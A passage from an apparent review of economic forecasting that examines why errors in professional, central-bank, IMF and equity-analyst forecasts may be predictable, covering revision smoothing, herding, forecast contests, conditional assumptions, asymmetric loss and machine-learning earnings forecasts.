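It doesn't explain much of the Bloomberg result either. When Baley and Turen use only the months when a forecaster made a change, the coefficient moves from −0.76 to −0.68. When they also remove the estimated pull of the consensus from each forecast, it shrinks to −0.29, but they drop the extra term in that step too, so the two figures are not fully comparable. The remaining overreaction is still statistically significant.

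### How smoothing imitates slow information

With a fixed cost, forecasters move rarely but by a lot. If the cost grows with the size of the change, they move often but only part of the way. Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider a forecaster who has full information but wants to tell clients a consistent story over time. Write fₜ for the new published forecast and fₜ₋₁ for the previous one. The forecaster minimizes the expected value of

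(x − fₜ)² + α(fₜ − fₜ₋₁)²,

where α measures how much the forecaster dislikes revisions compared with misses. If Eₜ is the forecaster's true expectation, setting the derivative with respect to fₜ to zero gives

Eₜ − fₜ = α(fₜ − fₜ₋₁).

Since x = Eₜ + v, where v is again an unforeseeable shock,

x − fₜ = α(fₜ − fₜ₋₁) + v.

The error is α times the revision, plus noise. If α is 1.23, a forecaster who has published 2.0% and then learns that inflation will be 3.0% moves to 2.45%. Averaged over the panel, this relationship is the same regression that sticky and noisy information produce, with α in place of λ/(1 − λ) or (1 − G)/G. The consensus alone therefore cannot show whether forecasters are slow to learn or slow to publish what they have learned.

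Coibion and Gorodnichenko's main reply is that households and financial markets, which have no forecasting reputation to protect, also adjust slowly. But this doesn't show how much of the professionals' coefficient is due to smoothing. They also argue that academics, who forecast purely for outsiders, should care most about their reputation and smooth most, yet academics had a lower coefficient than banks or other businesses in the Livingston survey. This argument is not strong, because an academic's salary seldom depends on inflation forecasts, while a bank's economist has to defend forecasts to clients and colleagues. One could just as well expect banks to smooth more.

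Coibion and Gorodnichenko also tested a version in which forecasters think ahead. A forecaster who dislikes revisions and expects to raise the forecast again next quarter should raise it more now, to spread the change out. For a given revision today, a larger expected revision next quarter should therefore go with a lower error. In the data, it went with a higher error. This is evidence against the explanation that forecasters are fully informed and only smooth their revisions, but not against the explanation that they smooth and are also slow to learn.

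The results for individual forecasters are stronger evidence against the smoothing explanation. If every forecaster smoothed, each one's revisions would predict their errors with a positive coefficient, but Bordalo and colleagues found mostly negative coefficients. Smoothing may still help make the consensus slow to adjust if something else, such as overconfidence, outweighs it in the individual data. It is more plausible as the main cause of slow consensus forecasts for unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals underreact too.

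### Staying close to the consensus or standing apart

Forecasters also compare themselves with each other. A forecaster who is wrong alone lacks the excuse that everybody else was wrong too, which is a reason to stay close to the consensus, or *herd*. But being right earns no special credit when everybody else is also right, which is a reason to stand apart. Economists have modelled both motives, notably Ottaviani and Sørensen in 2006.

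*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) assumes that forecasters share all their information and agree on the probability of every outcome. Some clients follow forecasts closely and judge forecasters on their long-term record. Others buy forecasts only occasionally and choose whoever did best last time, so forecasters compete to come first for this part of the market.

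Suppose ten forecasters know that growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Each must publish one of these numbers, and those who come closest share a prize. The most accurate forecast, measured by expected squared error, is 2%. If all ten publish it, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. A forecaster who alone switches to 3% has a 30% chance of winning the whole prize. The switch triples the expected reward but raises the expected squared error from 0.5 to 1.3.

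Others then have a reason to leave the crowd. Once two forecasters publish 1%, five publish 2% and three publish 3%, each again expects a tenth of the prize, so nobody can gain by changing their forecast. The spread of forecasts now matches the probabilities of the outcomes, as Laster and colleagues also find in their model. The forecasters all hold the same beliefs, but anyone who took the published numbers for those beliefs would think they disagreed. The consensus forecast of 2.1% equals the expected outcome, and its expected squared error of 0.49 is half that of the average forecaster.

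In their 1997 working paper, Laster and colleagues report that the consensus outperformed almost every forecaster, yet many departed from it substantially and regularly. This alone is weak evidence that they were seeking publicity, because an average would also beat most of its members if they were all honest and had different information. The differences between industries are stronger evidence. The paper's model predicts the largest departures from forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity, and the size of the departures varied by industry in the way the model implies.

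Eva and Winkler found that panelists whose forecasts were above the consensus in one survey tended to forecast too high in the next. Deliberate differentiation might also explain this pattern, because a forecaster who wants to be noticed may prefer not to correct it.

Contests can make forecasters appear to overreact when each has some private information. Suppose a private signal justifies moving from 2.0% to 2.5%. Most competitors haven't seen it and are nearer 2.0%, so a forecaster who wants to stand apart can move further from them by publishing 2.7%. If public news justifies the same move, competitors make it too, and the forecaster stands apart by moving less. Such a forecaster overreacts to private information and underreacts to public information. Gemmi and Valchev (2021), in *Public Information and Survey Expectations*, found this pattern in individual forecasts. After allowing for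 public information, they also estimated that information rigidity is about a third higher than earlier studies had found.

Adam and colleagues argue that overconfidence in private information would produce the same pattern. Forecasts made without any incentive to be different can help separate the two explanations. In *Biased Surveys* (2023), Gemmi and Valchev report that the bias does not appear in such forecasts, and the 2026 published version adds further tests that also support the strategic explanation.

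That comparison is the best evidence that professionals shade their forecasts, but three things make it hard to believe that strategy explains most individual overreaction:

- The US Survey of Professional Forecasters does not reveal who made which forecast, so a panelist can't win publicity through it. The incentive would matter only if panelists submit the same numbers that they give their clients. Many may do so, since it saves work.
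- Participants in the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues overreacted without any clients or competitors to impress.
- Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreact to some public figures, including the previous consensus, whereas a forecaster who wants to stand apart should underreact to them. They found similar patterns among people who are not professional forecasters.

The evidence on herding is no clearer. Baley and Turén show that Bloomberg participants who are far from the consensus are more likely to change their forecast, and usually move towards it. But an out-of-date forecast tends to be far from the consensus, and updating it would bring it closer even if the forecaster never looked at anyone else's. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén found no herding in the same survey. A model in which forecasters learned from the consensus implied less disagreement than the survey showed.

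Baley and Turen's estimates also depend heavily on the model. When they leave out the penalty for changing a forecast, the best-fitting w falls from about 0.7 to −0.43, meaning that forecasters want to differ from the consensus. In a February 2024 draft, universities and research centres cared most about the consensus and financial institutions least. In the December version, which matches a somewhat different set of statistics, financial institutions cared more about it than universities and research centres did.

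A randomized experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. The Social Science Prediction Platform describes one designed for the monthly survey of financial experts run by the research institute ZEW Mannheim. A random subset of participants learn what share of the others gave a lower forecast of German growth last time than they did, and the researchers can see whether this changes the participants' next forecasts.

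### When accuracy pays

If forecasters leave their numbers alone because changing them isn't worth the trouble, a reward for accuracy should make them update more often. Brazil's central bank offers one. In its Focus survey, professionals can change their forecast of the current month's inflation on any working day. In a monthly contest, the bank ranks the forecasts it has on file on a date announced in advance and publishes the names of the five most accurate institutions, which often advertise the result.

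Giacomini, Gaglianone and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive-Driven Inattention*, studied this survey's data from 2004 to 2015, which covered about 85 forecasters on average. About 10% of them updated on ordinary days, and 42% did on the day of the contest. Those who updated for the contest improved their accuracy by about 7 percentage points more than those who updated on ordinary days, which suggests some extra work. Giacomini and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the overall accuracy gain on contest days came from more forecasters updating and 30% from forecasters paying more attention.

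The Brazilian data cover the same people on both kinds of day, so they are stronger evidence than a comparison between types of forecaster. In the Bloomberg survey, for instance, consulting firms changed their forecasts in 47% of months and universities in 34%, but these institutions differ in many ways besides what they gain from accuracy. The Brazilian data cannot show how many of the additional updaters had just learned something and how many had known it for days without changing their published number.

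The contest does not seem to have made forecasters disagree more. Disagreement fell on contest days, and Giacomini and colleagues take this, along with conversations with a few participants, as evidence that forecasters were simply trying to be accurate. But the fall in disagreement is weak evidence. When four times as many people update, they replace many outdated forecasts, which could reduce disagreement even if some of the new forecasts were deliberately extreme.

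The contest's timing left an error that anyone could have corrected. The day after each contest, Brazil's statistics office publishes inflation for roughly the four weeks to mid-month, which overlaps heavily with what the panel is forecasting. Forecasters who updated that day improved their accuracy by about 34 points more than on an ordinary day. They knew both dates in advance, yet the share updating on the release day was no higher than usual, and almost nobody updated on both days. In simulations, Giacomini and colleagues find that the best day to hold the contest is the day the new figure comes out.

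## Central bank and IMF forecasts: when a forecast is also a policy statement

A central bank can change the outcome it forecasts. If it predicts that inflation will stay too high, people expect it to raise interest rates, and higher rates help make the prediction wrong. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also use forecasts to explain policy and to agree on it with governments. They may therefore have reasons to publish something other than their most accurate prediction, as private forecasters do when they compete for clients. A reader who understands those reasons could predict some of the errors.

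### The Federal Reserve's 2%

Four times a year, each Federal Reserve policymaker submits projections for inflation and other variables, and the Fed publishes the medians. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, found that the median inflation projection for two and three years ahead is always almost exactly 2%, the Fed's target. They conclude that the public can learn from these medians where policymakers want inflation to be, but little about where it is likely to be.

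The usual reply is that the Fed asks each policymaker for a projection that assumes appropriate monetary policy, meaning the interest-rate path that person thinks best, rather than for a plain prediction. In his speech *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, likewise describes the Fed's interest-rate projections as each policymaker's "preferred" path. A policymaker who believes the right policy can bring inflation back to 2% within three years will therefore project about 2%.

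Suppose an official thinks that an interest rate of 4% would bring inflation to 2.0%, but expects colleagues to choose 3.5%, which would leave inflation at 2.3%. The official submits a forecast of 2.0%, knowing that inflation will probably be 0.3 points higher.

A projection that never moves from 2% may even be the best forecast available. If policy offsets every foreseeable influence on inflation, only unforeseeable shocks remain, and inflation is as likely to end up above 2% as below it. So the lack of variation that Steil and Schuster found doesn't show whether the projections are poor forecasts. Neither does the error-on-revision test, because a projection that stays at 2% has no revisions. A better test would check whether inflation tends to end up above 2% when it was already high at the time of the projection.

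The reply is weaker for shorter horizons, because interest rates take time to affect inflation and an assumption about future policy therefore makes little difference to a forecast for the next few quarters. Steil and Schuster also state that the Fed's inflation forecasts have been less accurate than private ones for decades. Where the reply does hold, readers still get a number that was never meant to be the most likely outcome.

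### Assumed paths for energy prices and interest rates

The Bank of England follows a different convention. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets the interest rate and publishes a quarterly forecast. The main forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans. For energy, it normally uses futures prices, at which traders agree today to buy and sell later. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its invitation. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) explains that such a forecast describes what would happen if the assumptions held, which may differ from what the committee expects.

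Write z for the actual energy price or interest rate, z̄ for the assumed one, and k for the effect of a one-unit rise in z on inflation. If the model is otherwise correct,

forecast error = k(z − z̄) + v,

where v is an unforeseeable shock. The error is predictable only if somebody has a better guess of z than z̄. For example, suppose the market path implies an interest rate of 4%, most people expect 3.5%, and each point on the rate lowers inflation by 0.4 points. The expected error is then −0.4 × (3.5 − 4), or +0.2 points.

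In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and fall back towards 2% by the end of 2023. In the last quarter of 2022 inflation was 10.8%, which was 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that about half of this error came from energy prices, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bank had assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual one. But it had taken that assumption from the futures market, and a reader in August 2021 had no obviously better number, so this part of the error was, as far as anyone can tell, unpredictable.

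Under the Bank's usual assumptions, export prices in other countries explain nearly one more point. They may explain another two because companies passed on their costs unusually fast. Bank staff calculated these contributions in hindsight, using a model they had improved since 2021 for the energy contribution and estimating the extra two points from the price rises themselves. The 2021 model therefore might not have forecast the surge even with the right energy prices.

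In August 2022, with gas prices at their peak, the Bank assumed in its main forecast that they would stay high, although futures prices implied a fall. It published an alternative scenario based on futures, and in November it went back to using them for the main forecast. Gas prices then fell faster than futures had implied, and the long fall in output that the Bank had forecast did not happen. Anyone who trusted the futures market in August 2022 could have predicted that the economy would do better than the Bank's forecast, but there was reason to doubt that market because futures prices had not implied the rise a year earlier.

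The Bank also forecasts the most likely outcome, whereas the benchmark for rational forecasts is the average outcome. If inflation has a 70% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 5%, the most likely outcome is 2%, but the average is 2.9%. A forecast of 2% will be 0.9 percentage points too low on average, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Readers could allow for this because the Bank published its estimate of the average as well.

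### What the assumptions don't explain

After the peak, inflation stayed higher than the Bank expected. Forecasts made since August 2021 were on average too low by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation two years ahead, and by nearly 3 for wage growth. Energy prices can't explain this, because they fell by more than several of these forecasts had assumed. Bank staff think high inflation led workers to demand higher pay, which raised companies' costs and kept inflation high. They also think their models understated this effect.

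Bernanke found weaknesses in both the models and the way the Bank used them. The Bank's main model, COMPASS, assumes that people's long-run inflation expectations stay at 2%, and tends to predict that the economy will return to normal sooner than it does. Staff had come to rely less on it and more on other models and judgement. Each quarter they started from the previous forecast and adjusted it for new data, usually keeping earlier judgements and adding new ones. Staff and MPC members then discussed the result for several weeks until the committee could accept a common version. Members had no formal way to dissent from the forecast, although they could express disagreement in speeches.

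Bernanke warns that these small adjustments can hide a faulty model or a change in the economy. They could also make forecasts move too slowly, so that forecast errors can be predicted from revisions.

Bank staff tested for this in forecasts from 2015 to 2025. They found a significant link between revisions and errors for unemployment and, at some horizons, for GDP growth, but not for inflation. Past revisions also predicted later revisions for unemployment and GDP growth. The danger Bernanke describes may therefore be real, but it shows up more clearly in the unemployment forecasts than in the inflation forecasts that prompted the review. A single huge shock dominates the inflation record, so the test could easily have missed a moderate tendency to revise those forecasts too slowly.

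The staff compared the Bank's forecasts with statistical models that used only the data available at each date, to judge whether anyone could have done better at the time. The two simplest models had a typical error 10% to 20% larger than the Bank's for inflation one year ahead, but there was little difference two and three years ahead. Outside forecasters did about as well as the Bank, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks. Bernanke found that accuracy had worsened to a similar degree at six other central banks, and concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

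Other central banks and outside forecasters may share the Bank's methods or follow its forecasts, so their similar errors don't prove that the Bank's methods were sound. The simplest statistical model is more informative because it predicts inflation only from past inflation, so pressure to defend a target or satisfy a committee can't bias its forecasts. Yet in the staff's separate figures for 2022 to 2025, its two-year-ahead forecasts were too low by 3.9 points on average, the same as the Bank's. The Bank's policy role is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its inflation errors.

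The unemployment forecasts are a better example of a correctable error. Between 2015 and 2025 they were too high at every horizon, by 0.4 points on average one year ahead, and an internal evaluation had already pointed to a bias in 2015. One year ahead, the simple model's typical error was about 20% smaller than the Bank's. This was partly because the Bank again relied on an assumption, taking as given the government's announced end date for its pandemic job-support scheme, which the government kept extending.

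But such corrections can stop working. Unemployment has been higher than the Bank had forecast since late 2024, so subtracting the old average error would have made the forecast worse. Wage growth was on average 0.8 percentage points below two-year-ahead forecasts from 2015 to 2019, but 3.1 points above them from 2022 to 2025. Applying the old correction in the second period would have raised the average error from 3.1 to 3.9 points.

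### One forecast with two jobs

Taylor argues that the Bank's inflation forecast for two to three years ahead also served as unofficial guidance on interest rates. If the forecast showed inflation above 2% on the market's interest-rate path, readers inferred that the MPC thought the path was too low. When the models put inflation far from the target, the committee sometimes adjusted the forecast substantially to send the right signal.

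Between February 2025 and February 2026, the Bank's errors ran in one direction, and it kept lowering its inflation forecasts and raising its unemployment forecasts. Taylor attributes this partly to the market interest rates used in the forecasts. Those rates include compensation for risk, so they implied a higher path than investors expected. Rates that high should have pushed inflation below 2%, but the forecast still ended near 2% because it implicitly assumed a recovery in spending that never came.

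A careful reader could have noticed part of this, since the Bank's own survey of investors showed a lower expected path. The direction of the errors is harder to explain. If interest rates turn out lower than assumed, inflation should be higher than forecast, not lower, so the argument works only if the missing recovery in spending had a larger effect. Taylor had also wanted lower interest rates, a view the explanation supports. One year of errors is too little evidence to show whether the explanation is right.

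By 2026 the Bank had changed several of these practices. Its main forecast, which used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. Staff have improved how COMPASS handles energy prices, and in their tools for policy analysis, interest rates now affect the economy faster. They have also published the code and data they use to evaluate past forecasts.

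The most visible change is the greater use of scenarios. In February 2026 the Bank forecast that inflation would be 2.0% in April. Inflation that month was 2.8%, after the conflict with Iran pushed up energy prices. The Bank's April report contained no central forecast, only three scenarios with different assumptions about energy prices and wages. The Bank had last left out its central forecast in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario. Taylor accepts scenarios as a supplement, but thinks the Bank still needs a central forecast, because staff have to build each scenario as a departure from one.

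Scenarios make readers less likely to mistake a conditional forecast for a prediction. But they also make errors harder to detect. If the Bank publishes three paths for inflation without saying how likely each one is, nobody can calculate a forecast error, and a lasting bias could go unnoticed.

### The IMF: good news and bad news

At the IMF, a small team of economists for each country produces the forecasts in the *World Economic Outlook*. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, ran the error-on-revision test on forecasts published between 1990 and 2024, covering 188 countries and 13 variables. They treat each forecast as an individual's because a single team makes it. To compare responses to good and bad news, they used nine variables, such as growth, investment and unemployment, for which a rise is clearly good or bad.

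| Revisions | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 13 variables | −0.32 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| Good news, nine variables | −0.41 | −0.43 | −0.49 |
| Bad news, nine variables | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Good news, without revisions above 10 points | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| Bad news, without revisions above 10 points | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

IMF economists overreact, mainly to good news. When they raise a growth forecast for three years ahead by one percentage point, growth tends to be about half a point below the new forecast. When they lower it, the new forecast is about right. Forecast errors are more predictable for developing economies than for advanced ones.

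These are in-sample results. The regressions also remove the average error for each variable in each country, so they measure responses to news and leave out any general optimism. Aktuğ and Rezghi cite a study by Celasun and colleagues that found such optimism in the IMF's growth forecasts for 2004 to 2017, which were consistently too high whether or not the country had an IMF lending programme.

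Recessions account for some of the largest misses. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Forecasters generally expected recession years to be worse than other years, but underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over.

Two comparisons with private forecasters suggest that the IMF's incentives to be optimistic are not the main cause of its errors. The IMF lends to governments on the condition that they meet economic targets, and a gloomy forecast could make a programme look unworkable. But An, Jalles and Loungani found that private and official forecasters missed recessions about equally badly. Aktuğ and Rezghi also found the same overreaction to news in forecasts collected by Consensus Economics, which surveys mainly private forecasters.

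Aktuğ and Rezghi suggest instead that IMF economists pay closer attention when a mistake would do more damage, such as in a downturn or when the country has a programme. In their model, a forecaster's loss is

K × (forecast − outcome)²,

where K is larger in bad times. Learning about a country's long-run average takes effort, so the forecaster learns more when K is high, and then overreacts less to the latest figures. The loss still treats forecasts that are too high and too low as equally bad. The model can therefore explain a weaker response to bad news, but not why growth forecasts are too high on average.

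The results for lending programmes only partly fit this explanation. For good news two years ahead, the coefficient is −0.54 without a programme and about −0.07 with one, as the theory predicts. For bad news three years ahead, it is −0.16 without a programme and about −0.42 with one, so the economists who should have been paying most attention overreacted more. Aktuğ and Rezghi describe the response to bad news as largely unchanged, but the difference at three years is statistically significant.

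### When erring low costs more than erring high

Forecasters may also consider one direction of error worse than the other. Suppose each point by which a forecast is too low costs a, and each point by which it is too high costs b. Raising the forecast slightly helps if the outcome turns out higher and hurts if it turns out lower. At the best forecast the two effects balance:

a × P(too low) = b × P(too high), so P(too low) = b/(a + b).

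If a forecast that is too low does three times as much harm as one that is too high by the same amount, the best forecast is too low only a quarter of the time. Its errors therefore have a predictable direction, and correcting them would leave the forecaster worse off.

German forecasts of consumer spending show such a pattern. In *Inefficient forecast narratives*, Foltas (2025) examined 412 forecasts that research institutes published between 1998 and 2021, and only 28% were too low. The institutes' preferences could explain this if they considered a forecast that was too low about 2.6 times as bad as one that was too high.

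This explanation also implies that if the ratio of costs stays the same, 28% of forecasts should be too low, whatever the forecasters knew at the time. Nothing in the reports published with the forecasts should then help predict the direction of the error. To test this, Foltas split the reports into about 19,300 paragraphs, replaced all numbers and dates with placeholders, and trained a language model to predict from each paragraph whether the forecast would be too low or too high.

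The correlation between predicted and actual direction was 0.23 on paragraphs not used in training. When the model predicted that a forecast was too low, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. But overall it was right for only 68% of paragraphs, while always guessing "too high" would have been right for 73%. Its predictions were much better for the 12.8% of paragraphs where it was most confident, with a correlation of 0.77.

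Foltas read 150 of the paragraphs that the model had classified best. Paragraphs from forecasts that were too low often mentioned rising employment, higher wages and benefits, or low inflation, while those from forecasts that were too high often mentioned rising prices and taxes. The institutes seem to have known about these developments but underestimated how much they would change spending, especially when the developments mainly affected poorer households.

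However, the test doesn't show that a reader could have predicted the errors at the time. Foltas used 70% of the paragraphs for training and the rest for testing. All paragraphs in a report share the same forecast error, and unless the split kept each report together, paragraphs from the same report ended up in both groups. The model may then have learned to recognize a report or a year instead of a mistake in reasoning. Nearly half of the best-classified paragraphs from forecasts that were too low mention the minimum wage, which Germany introduced in 2015, so the model may have used the topic to identify the year. Training only on earlier reports and testing on later ones would avoid this problem.

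The institutes may also have worried more about forecasting too low in some years than in others. The text could then predict the direction of their errors even if they used all their information well.

Two other studies make it more plausible that such reports contain unused information. *Business-cycle reports and the efficiency of macroeconomic forecasts for Germany* found that the topics of reports from 1970 to 2017 helped explain errors in growth and inflation forecasts. According to *German forecasters' narratives*, Clements and Reade found that the text of the Bank of England's reports from 1997 to 2018 contained some information about the Bank's errors in forecasting GDP one and two quarters ahead. But the tone of the text didn't help predict how the Bank would revise its forecasts.

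## Company earnings forecasts: analysts compared with machine learning

Equity analysts have no policy to defend, and most work for banks and brokers whose clients use their forecasts to choose shares. For each company they follow, analysts predict earnings per share (annual profit divided by the number of shares), typically for the next one to three years. Matera (2025) notes in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* that analysts revise their forecasts most heavily right after the company's earnings call, where executives present the results and answer questions.

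Accuracy matters to analysts' careers. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) describes earnings forecasts as closely watched, quickly checked and central to how employers evaluate analysts, while forecasts of a company's capital spending matter less. But analysts also have reputational reasons to stay near the consensus, even when that makes them less accurate. *Experts' earning forecasts* mentions that they may be optimistic because their employers profit from rising share prices. In its data, forecasts were still about 10% too high one month before companies announced their results.

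Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2022) found in *Man vs. Machine Learning* that analysts are more optimistic the further ahead they forecast. In the US data up to 2019 used in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025), analysts forecast average earnings of $1.31 a share one year ahead, but companies earned $1.17. Two years ahead, analysts forecast $1.73 and companies earned $1.37.

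### Predicting analysts' errors from public data

Many researchers have tried to train programs to forecast company earnings better than analysts do. *Expectations Matter*, a study in *Management Science*, found that 80% of the machine-learning forecasts it tested were no better than the analysts'. The most accurate one consistently beat the analysts, largely by correcting for biases in their forecasts related to their past errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the company's share price. Its advantage has narrowed in recent years but remains substantial for small companies. An investor might have identified the best design early because it changed little over time, which reduces the usual concern that choosing a model in hindsight exaggerates what anyone could have gained. Share prices already allowed for most of the predictable bias and took up to nine months to allow for the rest.

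For corporate earnings as a whole, the gains look far larger. In *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*, Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a program on data from 1970 to 2005 and had it forecast until 2023, using only information available to investors at each date. The program could depart from the analysts' forecast only if doing so had improved accuracy in the period just before. Its forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's, according to NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026). Analysts consistently overestimated growth. In the 2008 financial crisis they extrapolated recent trends, while the program responded to credit risk, Treasury markets and surprise decisions by the Federal Reserve, all of which had moved sharply before earnings fell.

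Some of that success may reflect hindsight, because the program includes the measures of credit risk that Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma deliberately left out of their 2022 program.

The gain is probably also larger because it is measured on total earnings. Suppose each company's forecast error combines a part shared by all companies, with a variance of 0.1, and a part of its own, with a variance of 0.9. A program that removes the whole shared part reduces the squared error by 10% for a single company. It removes nearly all of the squared error for the average of thousands of companies, because their separate errors cancel out.

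Analysts forecasting individual companies' earnings seem to err mainly by reacting too slowly to news. Gao, Ma and Yuan (2026), whose results Swedroe summarizes in *When Analysts Get It Wrong*, trained a program to predict analysts' errors from 70 public characteristics of US companies between 1986 and 2022, using only earlier data at each date. Share prices had fallen by an average of 4% over the previous year where the program predicted the most excessive optimism, and had risen by 31% where it predicted the most excessive pessimism. Analysts had evidently not lowered their forecasts enough after bad news or raised them enough after good news.

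Share prices also adjusted slowly. Each month, Gao and colleagues sorted companies into ten groups by predicted error. Shares in the most optimistic group returned 0.08% a month, against 1.00% in the most pessimistic group. An investor could have bought the pessimistic group and bet against the optimistic one, but would have had to replace almost the whole portfolio every month, and trading costs would have reduced the monthly gain to about 0.49%.

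The gap in returns was even wider, at 1.25% a month, among companies that no analyst follows. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that investors in general underreact to news. The result suggests that biased analyst reports are not the only reason prices adjust slowly. But these companies have no analyst forecasts to correct, so the program's score for them only summarizes past returns and other characteristics.

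A small error in dating the data can make trading profits look much larger. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also predicted analysts' errors, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Trading on its predictions appeared to earn 1.54% a month after adjusting for risk. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) showed in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* that this profit came from look-ahead bias: the program had used information before it was public. When they removed the bias, the profit disappeared. In an appendix, Frank and colleagues trace the problem to a single input, the company's latest earnings. A forecast dated January, for example, must not use the previous year's earnings if the company publishes them in February.

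Even without this leak, a random forest in Frank and colleagues' replication had a squared error about 8% lower than the analysts' at one year and 3% lower at two years. Its two-year forecasts had almost none of the analysts' average optimism, but their other errors were larger. Subtracting the analysts' average error of $0.36 from each of their two-year forecasts would have reduced their squared error by 7%, more than the random forest did, but that average was known only in hindsight.

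### Why the bias changes direction

Analysts sometimes revise too much rather than too little. Banerjee and colleagues compared forecasts of earnings and capital spending that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day, between 2007 and 2025. They took the first forecasts after each year's results and measured how far the analyst had revised them a year later. Analysts underreacted when forecasting earnings and overreacted when forecasting capital spending. The consensus forecasts showed the same pattern.

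Differences between analysts or between companies cannot explain this. Noisy information cannot explain it either, because it never makes the consensus overreact. Banerjee and colleagues propose that analysts engage in wishful thinking. In their model, as in Baley and Turen's, forecasters are penalized for being inaccurate and for straying from the consensus. Analysts also enjoy believing that they will do well on both counts, so they persuade themselves that their information is more precise than it is. This makes their forecasts worse, and the resulting penalty limits how far they deceive themselves.

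If the penalty is high, analysts judge their private information roughly correctly but underreact to it, because they give it too little weight in order to stay close to the consensus. If the penalty is low, they trust their information so much that both individuals and the consensus overreact. If the penalty is moderate, individuals overreact while the consensus underreacts, as in the macroeconomic forecasts that Bordalo and colleagues studied. Earnings forecasts would be the high-penalty case and capital spending forecasts the low-penalty case.

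The model also implies more overreaction at longer horizons, where feedback is slow, and among experienced analysts, who face less scrutiny. Banerjee and colleagues find both patterns. If analysts simply learned from experience, all coefficients would move closer to zero. Experienced analysts do underreact less when forecasting earnings, but they overreact more when forecasting capital spending. Nobody has measured the penalty, though. Banerjee and colleagues infer it from features such as horizon and experience, which could affect forecasts in other ways. Analysts who follow a company for many years may also differ from those who stop.

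Analysts' errors also seem to depend on the kind of news. Matera used a language model to change the emphasis of executives' speeches from earnings calls without changing the figures, then used programs trained on real calls to predict earnings and analysts' forecasts from the altered speeches. More emphasis on uncertainty lowered predicted earnings by 0.41% of the share price but predicted analyst forecasts by only 0.09%. A more upbeat tone raised predicted forecasts more than predicted earnings. Analysts therefore seem to give tone too much weight and warnings too little, although these forecasts came from a program imitating analysts, not from analysts responding to the altered speeches.

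Analysts may also respond differently to large and small news. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) finds an S-shaped relationship between revisions and later errors in analysts' sales forecasts. Ordinary revisions tend to be too small and extreme ones too large. The error-on-revision test fits a single straight line to both, so its coefficient can depend on how many extreme revisions the sample contains.

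### Machine forecasts that fail the same test

Career concerns and wishful thinking don't affect programs, so one might expect their forecasts to pass the test. Frank and colleagues checked this with about 100,000 annual observations of US companies from 1986 to 2019. They used a random forest, gradient boosting and ridge regression. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The inputs included financial ratios, past earnings, economic indicators and the analysts' consensus forecast.

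| | Analysts | Ridge regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one year ahead | 0.959 | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| Coefficient, one year ahead | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| Squared error, two years ahead | 1.988 | 4.011 | 2.088 | 2.076 |
| Coefficient, two years ahead | −0.003 | −0.606 | −0.233 | −0.237 |

For forecasts one year ahead, the random forest's squared error was 7% lower than the analysts'. It avoided some large misses, but it was more accurate in only 52% of cases, and it reduced the average absolute error by less than 1%. About half of the reduction in squared error came from its forecasts being less optimistic on average. After 2013, the analysts were slightly more accurate than all three programs. Frank and colleagues think this is because analysts had begun to use machine learning themselves.

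At this horizon analysts underreacted, and the programs underreacted much less. Ridge regression's coefficient was closest to zero, but perhaps because its revisions were noisy rather than because it responded well to new information. Its forecasts from a year earlier were very erratic, so its revisions varied almost twice as much as the analysts'. If much of that variation is unrelated to the later error, it pulls the coefficient towards zero.

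In forecasts two years ahead, all three programs overreacted strongly, while the analysts showed almost no bias. But none of the programs was more accurate than the analysts, and the ridge regression's squared error was twice theirs. A program could have matched the analysts by copying their consensus forecast, which was one of its inputs. The result therefore shows that machine forecasts can overreact, but it isn't evidence that good machine forecasts do.

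### How regularization can produce the error

Frank and colleagues attribute these patterns to regularization, which shrinks a model's estimates and can help when there is little data. Suppose a signal's true coefficient is 0.5 and the estimate from a short record has a standard error of 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster halves every estimate, the average estimate is 0.25 too low, but the standard error falls to 0.25. The expected squared error is then 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, half the original. The forecasts are more accurate even though they give the signal too little weight on average.

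In their model, a company's underlying earnings have variance V, and a share ρ of them carries over to the next year. The forecaster sees these earnings only through a signal that contains noise, with variance N and persistence q. With a penalty p on the size of the coefficient, the forecaster multiplies the latest signal by

ρV/(V + N + p)

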